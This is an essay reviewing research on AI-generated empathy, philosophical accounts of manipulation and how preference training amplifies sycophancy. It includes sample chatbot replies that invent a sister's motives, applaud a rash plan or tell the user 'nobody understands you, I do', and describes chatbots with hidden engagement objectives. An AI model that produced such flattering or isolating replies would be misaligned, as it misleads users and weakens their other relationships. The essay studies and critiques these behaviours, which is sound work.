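The reviewers are inconsistent about which studies they combined. Their methods section includes the study by Ayers and colleagues, but their results section has the bowel disease study instead. The results section is probably right, because the reviewers also report that leaving out the bowel disease study raises the estimate to about 1.25. None of the ten studies was a randomised trial, and none followed patients over time.

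A newer study has the same problem as the Reddit comparison, but worse. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication* (Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues, 2026), 224 people in Germany rated two replies to one question from a health forum. A physiotherapist's reply gave about 55 words of general advice. ChatGPT-4's reply, which everyone saw second, was about 290 words long, with numbered sections and detailed exercises. On the combined empathy questions, 86% of participants rated ChatGPT higher. Schulz and colleagues warn that the difference in length and structure may have affected the ratings, and a single pair of replies can't show how much.

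Other studies had experts write the human replies. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) ran four preregistered experiments with 556 people, who rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than the experts'. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians rated psychological advice in Swedish without knowing who had written it. They judged the AI's advice highly empathetic and at least as good as the experts', so the models' appeal isn't limited to lay raters or to English.

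*Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction* cites a count of 15 healthcare comparisons. In 13 of them, blinded evaluators rated AI replies as more empathetic. It is now fairly well established that raters tend to prefer models' written replies, but less clear what that preference means.

### What the raters can judge

The raters are usually not the people who had the problem. Someone rating a reply to "I'm fine, just tired of everything" has no more information about the writer than the model had. If the model produces a kind paragraph about burnout at work, the rater may give it full marks, even though the writer was talking about a marriage. The rater has to guess both how the writer feels and how the reply would make the writer feel, and the researchers check neither guess.

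Raters may also give similar scores to every quality they are asked about. In the study by Schulz and colleagues, 86% of participants rated ChatGPT higher for empathy and 87% rated it higher for being easy to understand. ChatGPT may have been better at both, or participants may have formed one overall impression and repeated it on every question.

A caring tone can make mistakes harder to notice. In the German study, physicians judged a few of ChatGPT's answers potentially harmful, but the patients couldn't identify those answers and rated them highly. Patients' ratings therefore can't be relied on to catch bad advice. ChatGPT still gave fewer harmful answers than the human experts did.

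Ratings also depend on what people express, which may differ from what they feel. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (2026), 968 people offered support to a language model that played someone with a realistic problem. They reported feeling empathy but often failed to express it, so a rater reading their messages would have underestimated how much they cared. The Swedish clinicians may have made the opposite mistake, since the AI's advice did particularly well on emotional empathy, which the AI presumably didn't have. Researchers can at least ask about the different kinds of empathy separately, as *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) did for relationship advice.

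*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) identifies another limitation in its title. Lee and colleagues tried out twenty models before their experiment and found that all the replies followed a similar template. A formula that seems attentive the first time may irritate someone who hears it every evening, and ratings of single replies can't measure this.

### When people learn that a machine wrote the reply

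According to *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, people rate the language of AI replies as more empathetic than that of human replies, but they rate a reply as less empathetic when they believe an AI wrote it. To separate these effects, researchers can show the same text to different people and change only the stated author.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak in which 501 people recorded themselves talking about a complicated situation in their own lives. Each received a written reply, either from another person or from Bing's chatbot, and rated how heard it made them feel. Yin and colleagues concluded that AI can help people feel heard, but that labeling a reply as AI-generated reduces this effect.

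Richter and colleagues report that participants in experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues rated the AI's messages as more compassionate even when they knew an AI had written them. But *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review by Ong, Goldenberg, Inzlicht and Perry, describes a paradox in which people may rate AI as more empathetic and still choose empathy from a human, even if they have to wait for it.

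One explanation in the Association for Psychological Science article is that human empathy requires sacrifice. We learn something about a friendship when a friend gives up time and sleep to listen, whereas a chatbot can produce the same words without giving up anything. If this is right, blind ratings leave out part of what people want from empathy, because raters don't know who is offering it.

Telling raters the source creates a different problem, because their scores then depend partly on their opinion of AI. A good experiment would therefore include both labelled and unlabelled replies. Lee and colleagues found that each model had a recognisable style, including its use of emojis, so some raters may guess the source even without labels. If those raters gave the models lower scores as a result, the blind experiments slightly underestimate how much people like the text itself.

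### Models as judges

Collecting human ratings is slow, so developers would like models to judge replies instead. In a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026, Kumar and colleagues tested whether models can do this. They used 200 conversations, 50 from each of four collections, in which one side described a problem and the other offered support. Each collection had its own framework, or set of questions, with 21 questions in total across the four. Three experts, three models and a varying number of crowd workers answered them.

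The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. They argue that F1 is misleading here, partly because it falls when a scale has more points. The experts' F1 averaged 64 on a three-point scale and 32 on a seven-point scale, although their kappa was higher on the seven-point scale.

Across the 21 questions, the median agreement was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between the experts' median rating and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Crowd workers reached just 0.33 with the experts. (The paper's discussion says 0.20, but the values in its table give 0.33.) Agreement varied a great deal from question to question:

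| What the question asks about the supporter | Experts with each other | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they encourage the person to say more? | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Did they give practical advice? | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Did they validate the person's emotions? | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Did they paraphrase to show understanding? | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Did they show that they understood the person's feelings? | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
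| Did they dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Experts and Gemini agreed most about explicit features of the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agreed least about whether the supporter had dismissed the person's emotions, which is one of the more serious mistakes in a supportive reply. Dismissive replies may have been rare in the sample, which tends to lower kappa, but the experts reached a kappa of 0.49 with each other on the same conversations.

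In one conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. The crowd workers gave four different interpretations. One agreed with the experts, and another thought the remark validated the person's emotions.

The comparison between 0.60 and 0.58 slightly favors Gemini. Its score measures agreement with the median of three experts' ratings, which is more stable than one expert's rating. Its prompt also included three conversations with the experts' scores and an explanation of empathic communication based on the researchers' reading of the literature. The experts were three of the paper's authors, so the study mostly shows that Gemini can learn to apply this team's standards, which is still useful.

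All of the supporters were human, so the study didn't test how well models judge replies written by chatbots. In one of the four collections, a language model played the person with the problem. The experts could still rate how well the supporters in those 50 conversations showed understanding, even though the model had no feelings to understand.

Experts and a model can agree on their ratings of a reply that misreads the writer, because the questions concern visible features of the reply. For example, Sam might write that his sister cancelled dinner, and a supporter might reply, "So you're worried that she's ill." Experts and a model could agree perfectly that the supporter has paraphrased, even though Sam is hurt and hasn't thought about his sister's health. A careful reader might catch this mistake, but when the writer has left out the important part, no reader can, even if all the readers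 agree.

One collection, from the study by Yin and colleagues, includes ratings by the people who received the replies, who could say whether they felt understood. On six of its questions, the experts' median agreement with the recipients was 0.11, compared with 0.33 for the crowd workers, who were not experts. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) describes models as much better judges than non-experts. That is true if the experts set the standard, but on these six questions the non-experts agreed more closely with the recipients.

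Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients and crowd workers may both tend to score generously out of politeness. The crowd workers' ratings were indeed higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 questions. But politeness may not fully explain the recipients' scores, because recipients also know things about their own situation that an expert can't see. We would need the recipients' reasons as well as their scores to tell these explanations apart.

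### A crowd and a placebo

In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, which *Perspectives on Psychological Science* published online in March 2026, Dartmouth College psychologist Mark Thornton uses the wisdom of the crowd to explain why people like the models' replies so much. When hundreds of visitors to a livestock fair guess an animal's weight, their average is usually closer than most of the individual guesses. Models learn from the writing of an enormous number of people, so their replies may similarly smooth out each person's clumsiness.

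The mathematics of crowds helps to show how far this comparison goes. Suppose that n people make guesses, that each person's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average's error is

σ²(1 − ρ)/n + ρσ²

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0, and averaging 100 guesses cuts the variance to a hundredth. If ρ is 0.3, the variance never falls below 30% of its original value, however many people take part. Averaging therefore reduces the errors people make independently but not the ones they share. Someone hearing Sam complain about his sister will often take his side to be kind. If most people do this, a synthesis of their replies will also take Sam's side.

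If Thornton is right, we would expect the similar templates that Lee and colleagues noticed. His account also explains why a model can outscore a single research assistant without understanding anyone better than she does. The experiments compare one person's attempt with something closer to a polished collective effort. A direct test would be to combine the best parts of several people's replies to the same post and see whether the model's reply still gets higher ratings.

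But averaging doesn't fully explain a chatbot's manner. Lee and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for replies that showed very little understanding. In one, GPT-4 told a young woman who wanted to comfort a heartbroken colleague that the colleague would get over it. The model had learned from the same human writing in both cases, and the instructions determined which kind of reply it produced. Developers also train models on user ratings, which favors replies that people like, and these aren't necessarily average.

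Thornton also compares AI empathy to a placebo. A sugar pill can make a patient feel better, but many people still think a doctor shouldn't prescribe one, especially if it requires misleading the patient. He suggests that, similarly, even clear benefits may not be enough to justify using AI for empathy. The evidence on labels is relevant because if people feel heard only because they believe someone cares about them, the benefit depends on a false belief. If they still feel better when they know they are talking to a machine, the objection based on deception is much weaker, though someone could object for other reasons, such as the effect on users' friendships.

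### Is it enough to seem empathetic?

Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues argue in *In praise of empathic AI* that AI expressions of empathy could improve human welfare, partly because a model can simulate empathy without some of the biases that affect people. On this view, how the recipient feels matters most. The view has some merit, because a friend who cares deeply but says the wrong thing may leave us feeling worse. This gap between feeling and expression may be common, since in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, coaching from a language model significantly improved how well participants expressed empathy.

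The study by Yin and colleagues is probably the best evidence for this position among the rating experiments, because the participants were talking about their own lives and said how heard they felt. It is evidence of a benefit they noticed immediately after reading one message. *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction* also cites research in which a scripted chatbot with prewritten empathetic messages slightly and briefly improved people's mood. This suggests that comforting words can help even when nothing has interpreted the person's situation in any depth.

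Perceived empathy is worth measuring as long as nobody treats it as a measure of understanding, because a person can feel comforted by a reply that is wrong about how they feel and can dislike one that is right.

### Empathy or flattery?

The questionnaires make it hard to distinguish empathy from flattery. Kumar and colleagues used a framework from the study by Yin and colleagues to measure how far a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. For eight of the framework's nine questions, the experts' ratings had a variance inflation factor above 10, which means that ratings on the other questions predicted more than 90% of the variation in that question's ratings. If experts barely separate feeling understood from feeling affirmed, their scores can't show which of the two a reply achieved.

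A reply that sided with Sam against his sister would affirm him more strongly than one that asked why she cancelled, and it might well make him feel more accepted, at least that night. None of the framework's nine questions covers whether the reply was right about his sister, or whether it stated as fact something the model had no way of knowing.

Researchers could test whether empathy ratings measure understanding by writing pairs of replies that are equally warm and long, where only one endorses a claim that the message's writer has no evidence for. They could do the same with replies that misread the writer's emotion, using the writer's own label as the standard. If raters score the flattering or mistaken replies as highly as the others, the ratings don't measure understanding. A developer who keeps whichever version of a chatbot scores higher could then make it more flattering without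 intending to.

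## Where emotional support ends and manipulation begins

Maya writes to a chatbot, "My sister had a party and left me out. I'm cutting her off." Her message expresses a feeling, hints at a belief about her sister's motives, and states a plan. A warm reply could respond to any of these or offer something else.

| Label | Reply |
|---|---|
| Hurt | "It must hurt that your own sister had a party without you." |
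| Blame | "She knew exactly what she was doing. She wanted to hurt you." |
| Applause | "Good for you. Cutting her off is the strong thing to do." |
| Only me | "Nobody in your family understands you. I do, and I'm always here." |

People might rate all four replies as highly empathetic. Deciding which ones support Maya and which manipulate her requires clearer definitions of support and manipulation.

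### Validating a feeling without endorsing a plan

The psychologist Marsha Linehan developed dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT) for people with intense emotions and a high risk of suicide. It relies heavily on validation, which Linehan divides into six levels. In *Levels of Validation*, she tells therapists to pay attention first, then reflect back what they observe without judgement. A guide from Palo Alto University describes the later levels. The table shows how a therapist might use each level with Maya.

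| Level | What the therapist does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays attention | "When did you find out?" |
| 2 | Reflects back accurately, adding nothing | "She left you out, and now you want to end contact. Is that right?" |
| 3 | Says what the client hasn't said, as a question | "Are you worried that she doesn't want you around?" |
| 4 | Connects the reaction to the client's history or biology | "She left you out at school too, so I can see why this hit you hard." |
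| 5 | Says that the reaction is normal | "Most people would be hurt by that." |
| 6 | Speaks as they would to anyone else, without talking down | "I'd be hurt too. What do you want to happen with her?" |

The handout *Six Levels of Validation* adds that the listener doesn't have to agree with the other person's perceptions or feelings, and the Palo Alto guide says behaviour can be understandable without being acceptable or effective. A therapist can therefore validate Maya's anger and still think cutting off her sister is a bad idea.

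By these standards, only the hurt reply is validation. The blame reply resembles level 3, but it makes a statement where a therapist would ask a question, and it is about the mind of someone who isn't in the conversation. The applause reply endorses the plan. Level 5 needs care because the guide allows therapists to normalise behaviour as well as feelings. "Most people would be hurt" is safe to say to Maya, but "anyone would cut her off" comes close to applause.

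Even the hurt reply could be wrong, because Maya never said she was hurt. She might be furious, or relieved to have an excuse. Models' judgments of what writers felt often differ from the writers' own, so "How are you feeling about it?" might be a better start. Level 6 has a different problem, since a chatbot without feelings can't truthfully say "I'd be hurt too", though it can still avoid talking down to her.

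Level 4 requires the chatbot to know about Maya's past. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of how manipulative conversations change people's beliefs, notes that personalisation can make it hard to tell support from exploitation. A chatbot that remembers Maya's school days could use them to explain why the party upset her so much. It could also bring them up whenever she seemed about to forgive her sister.

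Linehan points out that therapists who validate clients are also teaching them to validate other people. Maya could learn to tell her sister, "I can see why you wanted a small party, but I was hurt." The only-me reply teaches her to expect understanding only from the chatbot.

However, failing to validate someone isn't the same as manipulating them. A loyal friend might applaud Maya's decision because they think it is right. To call the same words manipulation when they come from a chatbot, we need to explain what manipulation adds.

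### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) lists ten tactics that people commonly call manipulative. They include making someone feel guilty, exaggerating the advantages of a choice, and making someone doubt their own judgement so that they will rely on the manipulator's. Some of these tactics involve trickery and others involve pressure, so a definition that fits one group often leaves out the other.

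#### Hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Persuasion gives people reasons or incentives to consider, while coercion leaves them only one acceptable option. In both cases, people know what is happening. Manipulation influences them in a way they aren't conscious of and couldn't easily discover.

They illustrate this with two groups of friends. You love martinis but shouldn't drink, and one group parades martinis in front of you. Susser and colleagues say this isn't manipulation, because you can see the attempt and decide how to respond. The other group knows you worry about your weight and secretly agrees to post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them. You stay sober, as you think you should, but your friends have manipulated you.

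*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* argues that the deeper harm of online manipulation is to autonomy, a person's ability to make decisions for their own reasons. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so any loss of autonomy requires separate evidence. This dispute matters more for explaining why manipulation is wrong than for identifying it.

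In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In one of his examples, a father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes there. He hides nothing, but she feels so guilty that she cancels her trip. In another, a worker openly drinks in front of a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic, hoping she will relapse and so miss out on a promotion.

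The worker uses the same method as the friends with the martinis, so Susser and colleagues would have to say that he isn't manipulating his colleague either, which is hard to accept. The only-me reply raises a similar problem. Maya might know that the app is designed to keep her talking and still begin to believe that her family doesn't understand her.

Klenk also objects that, on the hidden-influence account, influence stops being manipulation if the victim notices it. Susser and colleagues can answer that a manipulator whose target sees through the trick has tried to manipulate and failed. That answer is reasonable, but when judging a chatbot, we care about the attempt. We wouldn't think better of the only-me reply because Maya saw through it.

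#### Faulty mental states

Robert Noggle first published his account of manipulation in 1996. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the decision. On his account, manipulating someone means trying to make their mental states fall short of these ideals.

This fits the blame reply well. Nothing in Maya's message shows that her sister wanted to hurt her, and someone who believes she did will probably be angrier than the facts justify. The applause reply could distort her attention by emphasising her strength and ignoring what she might lose. Even the hurt reply could do it if the chatbot called a mild disappointment a devastating betrayal.

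Noggle's 1996 version judges manipulation by the manipulator's own view of the ideals, so a friend who sincerely tells Maya that her sister is cruel may be wrong but isn't manipulating her. Other philosophers use an objective standard. By that standard, whether the blame reply is manipulative could depend on what the sister intended, which neither Maya nor the chatbot knows. It would be odd if a chatbot that invented a motive escaped criticism because it happened to guess correctly.

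Susser and colleagues object that manipulation can also improve a decision, as the calorie articles did. Noggle has since proposed a broader account in which manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes, including acting against their better judgement. It also covers some cases of pressure, such as nagging, that involve no false belief.

#### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own account moves the focus to how the manipulator chooses a method. M aims to manipulate S if and only if:

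- M aims to get S to do, think or feel something by using some method, and
- M disregards whether that method shows S any reasons that S may have to do, think or feel it.

The manipulator doesn't have to give bad reasons or hide anything. The father in the New York example may have good reasons to worry, but he uses guilt because it works. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk calls this "indifference". He replaced his earlier word, "carelessness", because it suggested laziness, and manipulators often plan very carefully.

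Klenk's account seems to handle the blame reply better than asking whether the claim is true. A chatbot that says whatever Maya wants to hear is indifferent to her reasons, even if her sister did mean to hurt her. The account's disadvantage is that it is very broad. Klenk accepts that it includes parents who get small children to behave without explaining why, and he suspects that manipulation is often permissible. Calling a reply manipulative in his sense therefore doesn't settle whether it is wrong.

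The accounts give the following verdicts on the four replies.

| Reply | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurt | No, unless the warmth has a purpose Maya couldn't easily discover | No, unless it exaggerates her hurt | No, unless any warm words would have done |
| Blame | Yes, if Maya takes it for a judgement and its real purpose is to please her | Yes, if the speaker thinks the claim is unfounded | Yes, if the speaker doesn't care whether it gives her a reason for blame |
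| Applause | Yes, if praise is a hidden way to keep her approval | Yes, if the speaker thinks the plan is unwise | Yes, if the speaker doesn't care whether it gives her a reason for the break |
| Only me | Yes, if it conceals an aim such as keeping her online | Yes, if the speaker knows it has no basis for the claim | Yes, if anything that kept her talking would have done |

Every verdict is conditional, usually on what the speaker knows or wants, so the wording of a reply is rarely enough to show whether it is manipulative. The wording comes closest to being enough in the only-me reply, because nothing in Maya's message supports that reply and it's hard to see how it would help her.

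### When nobody knows what the system intends

Accounts of manipulation that require intention are hard to apply to language models, because it isn't clear that a model wants anything. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, describes Noggle's account as requiring an agent who intentionally influences someone else's attitudes. Susser and colleagues also speak of intentional influence. Applied strictly, these accounts imply that the chatbot can't manipulate Maya unless it has intentions, but that its developer can manipulate her by building it to exploit her.

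But suppose the developer has no such plan either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tests many versions of an app and keeps the ones that increase use. It could select features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. In the same way, an algorithm that tested a thousand closing lines could select "I'm always here" without anyone at the company having read it.

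We could say that this isn't manipulation because nobody intended it, but that wouldn't help Maya. We could also drop the requirement of intention, or say that software manipulates people only in a looser sense. Or we could hold developers responsible for not taking enough care to prevent it. The philosopher Marcia Baron's view of human manipulators supports this last approach. She argues that someone who aims to get their way and is reckless about how they do it can manipulate another person, even if they aren't aware of that aim.

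Klenk's account is easier to apply to software. Its first condition still mentions an aim, but *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* requires only that the influence not be accidental, and gives recommender systems and generative AI as examples. A chatbot's flattery isn't accidental if its developers' training method rewarded it. And a system can be indifferent to Maya's reasons without having any attitude towards them, if those reasons played no part in selecting the reply.

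*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately getting around or weakening a person's ability to reason. A test based on that definition can detect a model's influence on someone's reasoning, but showing that the influence was deliberate requires further evidence.

#### Four criteria for AI systems

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) divide the problem into incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They don't claim that these form an agreed definition, but each gives researchers a question they could try to answer.

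An incentive exists if influencing people increases the reward that a system receives in training. Carroll and colleagues represent this with causal diagrams. For Maya, the diagram would include this path:

reply → Maya's feelings about the chatbot → her rating → reward

A system trained on ratings has an incentive to influence Maya's feelings, because they affect how she rates its replies. All four replies could raise a rating, including the hurt reply, so an incentive alone doesn't show that a reply is manipulative. The period over which developers measure the reward also matters. The blame and applause replies could earn a reward immediately, but the only-me reply makes most sense for a system whose reward depends on Maya coming back for weeks. Even without such a reward, a model could produce the only-me reply by imitating manipulative characters in novels.

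Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition makes no claim about consciousness. One proposal they cite, by Hal Ashton, requires that the system have alternatives, be able to observe the result, foresee that its action will cause the result, and benefit from it. The only-me reply would be intentional if the system could have said something else, could observe whether Maya returned, predicted that the reply would bring her back, and gained from her return. The same conditions apply to the other three replies, where the result is a high rating.

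Foresight is the hardest of these to establish, because researchers can't easily read a language model's predictions from its internal activity. They could instead train the model further on ratings from users who mark down replies that take their side. If the model then stopped giving the blame reply, that would be some evidence that the reply had depended on its effect on ratings. But this could show only how training had shaped the model, not that the model had planned anything when it answered Maya.

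Covertness is how unaware a person is of the way a system is trying to change them. Maya can see what each reply says, including the praise in the applause reply, but not why the system chose it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say in general which facts a person must know before an influence stops being covert. Asking Maya whether the chatbot was influencing her wouldn't settle it, because people tend to agree with whatever a question suggests.

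One approach they discuss for judging harm is to ask whether the person would have been better off if the system had acted differently. The hurt reply probably does little harm. The blame and applause replies could end Maya's relationship with her sister, but we can't tell whether they did without knowing what she would have done otherwise. She might have calmed down by morning or phoned a friend who said the same thing. And if her sister has been cruel to her for years, losing touch might be good for Maya.

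### Four objections

#### Therapists and friends steer feelings too

A therapist who calms Maya's rage has changed her feelings, and probably meant to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that plenty of emotional influence seems harmless, such as dressing up for a date or asking someone to imagine being treated the way they treat others. Shlomo Cohen counts soothing someone's insecurities to make a conversation easier as manipulation, but concludes that manipulation isn't typically bad.

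Even if we accept Cohen's argument and use the word that broadly, we still need to know which cases are wrong. Influencing feelings is not wrong in itself under any of the three accounts. A therapist calms Maya so that she can think more clearly about her sister, and would probably say so if she asked. Maya has also agreed to that kind of help. Patricia Greenspan usefully suggests that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship, though those terms are much less settled between a person and a chatbot than between a client and a therapist.

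Manipulation is harder to judge when it helps the person. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man who manipulates a woman into keeping to her decision to leave an abusive partner when she is tempted to go back. He may be right to do it, but an honest way of helping her would have been better. If Maya's sister had been violent, a chatbot could support the break by reminding Maya of what happened and why she decided to leave, without telling her that nobody else understands.

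#### Users may want affirmation

Maya might not want advice tonight and could write, "Please just be on my side." Carroll and colleagues accept that people can meaningfully consent to influence, for instance by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. Refusing Maya's request on the assumption that she doesn't know what is good for her would be disrespectful.

The hurt reply already gives Maya much of what she asked for. A request for comfort isn't obviously a request for invented facts, and she can't consent to a false accusation on her sister's behalf. But if she asked the chatbot to write the angriest possible speech against her sister, the blame reply would be fine, because she and the chatbot would both be treating it as an exercise.

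Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they want a system to influence them, and afterwards whether they approve of the change. The earlier answer is more trustworthy, because if the chatbot has convinced Maya that she is better off without her sister, she will naturally approve of what it did.

#### Openly artificial comfort may deceive nobody

Maya knows she is talking to a machine, which removes much of the worry about deception in Thornton's placebo comparison. This is a strong defence of the hurt reply, as long as the chatbot doesn't claim to share her pain.

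Disclosing that a reply is artificial is a weak defence of the other three replies. Maya can know she is talking to a chatbot without knowing that it would have blamed her if her sister had written first, or that the company makes money when she stays. The blame reply can also leave her with a false belief about her sister, whatever she believes about the chatbot.

#### Withholding warmth can also do harm

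A developer afraid of manipulating people could make a chatbot answer Maya with "I can't comment on family relationships." Baron treats manipulativeness as one of two opposite vices. The other is failing to offer help or advice that someone needs, and her example is letting a drunk guest drive home. A chatbot that ignored signs of danger in a message would fail in much the same way.

In the Harvard Gazette discussion, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School says that people feel less lonely after talking to a caring chatbot, and that the loneliest benefit most. The relief is gone by the next day. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, thinks this pattern suggests that the technology is addictive.

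Temporary relief alone doesn't show that the chatbot is addictive. A meal doesn't prevent hunger the next day, and we don't call meals addictive for that reason. The relief would be more worrying if it replaced things that could reduce Maya's loneliness for longer, such as making up with her sister. All three accounts allow warmth, so a developer can keep the hurt reply and drop the only-me reply without making the chatbot cold.

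### Signs that researchers could look for

The philosopher Anne Barnhill argues that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than identifying the feature that makes people complain of it. The accounts above point to several such features, and some are much easier to measure than others.

#### Does the reply change when the facts change?

This is the easiest to test, because it needs no human participants. Researchers could add a detail to Maya's message, such as that the party was only for her sister's colleagues or that the invitation went to an old address. The chatbot should then be less willing to blame the sister, and more willing if Maya instead adds that her sister has excluded her for years and laughed about it.

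They should also change details irrelevant to the sister's motives. If Maya threatens to delete the app, the chatbot's opinion of her sister should stay the same. If the chatbot then takes Maya's side, her approval is probably affecting the answer more than her reasons are. If she sounds more upset, the reply can reasonably become gentler, but its factual claims should not change.

A chatbot could pass this test and still manipulate people with accurate information. Carroll and colleagues give the example of stopping someone from boarding a plane by telling them about real crashes. A chatbot that reminded Maya only of the bad times with her sister would be doing something similar, so researchers should also check what it leaves out.

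#### Would the influence survive disclosure?

The hidden-influence account raises the question of whether Maya would still think her sister meant to hurt her after learning that developers had trained the chatbot on ratings from people who like agreement. Researchers can test this by telling a randomly chosen half of the participants how the system works and comparing how much each group's beliefs change.

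*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests whether an interface that exposes a chatbot's tactics reduces the chatbot's influence. Participants talk to a chatbot with a hidden objective, and the study measures short-term changes in their beliefs. This measure is reasonable because researchers shouldn't cause anyone lasting harm to prove that a chatbot can, but it can't show whether people would act on their changed beliefs, for example by ending a relationship with a sister.

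Disclosure might also make people discount good advice, so researchers would need to put the same kind of notice on honest replies and see whether manipulative replies lose more of their influence. A reply that still influences people after disclosure may still be manipulative, because guilt trips can work even on people who recognise them.

#### Whose goal does the reply serve?

Whose goal a reply serves may be the most important question, and it is the hardest for outsiders to answer. The hurt reply could serve both Maya's goal of feeling understood and the company's goal of keeping a customer, and there is nothing wrong with that. The test is how the system replies when the two goals conflict, for instance when Maya says she should stop chatting and go to bed. Outsiders can look for signs of conflict then, including the farewell tactics that *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025)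 catalogues, but to find out why a system uses them, they usually need the company's records of what it rewarded.

*CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation over several turns, uses the model's written reasoning as evidence of its purpose. It counts exaggerated empathy as a manipulative strategy when the reasoning shows an ulterior purpose and the reply uses false warmth to build trust. Stating an unverified conclusion with certainty counts as fabrication under its rules, so the blame reply would count too.

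Checking the model's reasoning for a plan is a practical way to distinguish the hurt reply from the same words with a hidden aim. However, that reasoning may be incomplete, so finding no plan in it doesn't show that the reply had no hidden aim. Developers could learn more by training otherwise identical models on different rewards and comparing how they answer Maya.

#### Does it strengthen or weaken other ties?

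Researchers can code replies for this fairly easily. "Have you asked her why?" and "Is there a friend you could talk to?" point Maya towards other people, while the only-me reply points her away from them. *CogManip* has a dependency category, which includes a chatbot emphasising its own uniqueness and belittling outside help. Researchers need to apply another of its markers, withholding concrete solutions for two or more turns, with care, because a good listener may also spend several turns validating someone before suggesting anything.

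The effect on Maya's life is much harder to measure than the chatbot's wording. A study would have to follow people for months, record how often they saw friends and family, and compare them with similar people who didn't use the chatbot. Losing a relationship isn't always bad, since some people are right to cut off a relative. Researchers should therefore look at all of a person's relationships together, and ask each person at the start which ones they hope to keep.

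## Training experiments on warmth and user approval

Outsiders can rarely see what a company rewarded when it trained a chatbot, but researchers can train their own models, vary the reward or the tone of the example replies, and compare the results.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

A newly built language model only continues text. To turn it into a chatbot, developers usually train it on human preferences. They first collect pairs of replies and ask people which reply in each pair they prefer. For example, Maya's message about her sister's party might get the replies "That must hurt. Do you know why she left you out?" and "She wanted to hurt you."

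The developers then use these choices to train a reward model, which gives every reply a score, r. In the widely used Bradley-Terry model, the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reply that blames the sister wins 55% of raters' comparisons, its score must be about 0.2 higher than the other reply's, because ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2.

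Finally, the developers train the chatbot to give higher-scoring replies without letting it change too much. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write this goal as maximising

average reward − KL / β

KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the chatbot's replies have moved from the original model's, and a larger β allows more movement. The ideal solution multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

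Suppose the original model blames the sister 30% of the time and asks Maya the question the rest of the time. The table shows how training changes that percentage.

| Strength of training (β) | How often the chatbot blames the sister |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 96% |

Nearly half the raters preferred the question, but after strong training the chatbot hardly ever asks it.

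Developers can also use the reward model without further training, by having the chatbot write several replies and sending the one with the highest score. With four replies, there is a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) that at least one blames the sister, and a reply that blames her always scores highest, even if raters preferred such replies by only 51 to 49.

Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result. Training makes a model more sycophantic exactly when, among the replies the original model would give, agreeing with a user's false belief has a positive covariance with e^(βr), where r is a reply's reward score and β is how strongly training favors high scores. Under light training, this means that agreeing replies score higher on average. Under heavy training, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can be enough, even if most score badly.

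The effect also depends on how unsure the original model was. It is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the original model's chance of agreeing, so a model that almost never agrees with a false claim hardly changes. This gives some protection against agreeing with false claims about the shape of the Earth, but probably much less against agreeing with false claims about what Maya's sister intended.

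According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views. In their own experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this changed models' behaviour in every setup they tried.

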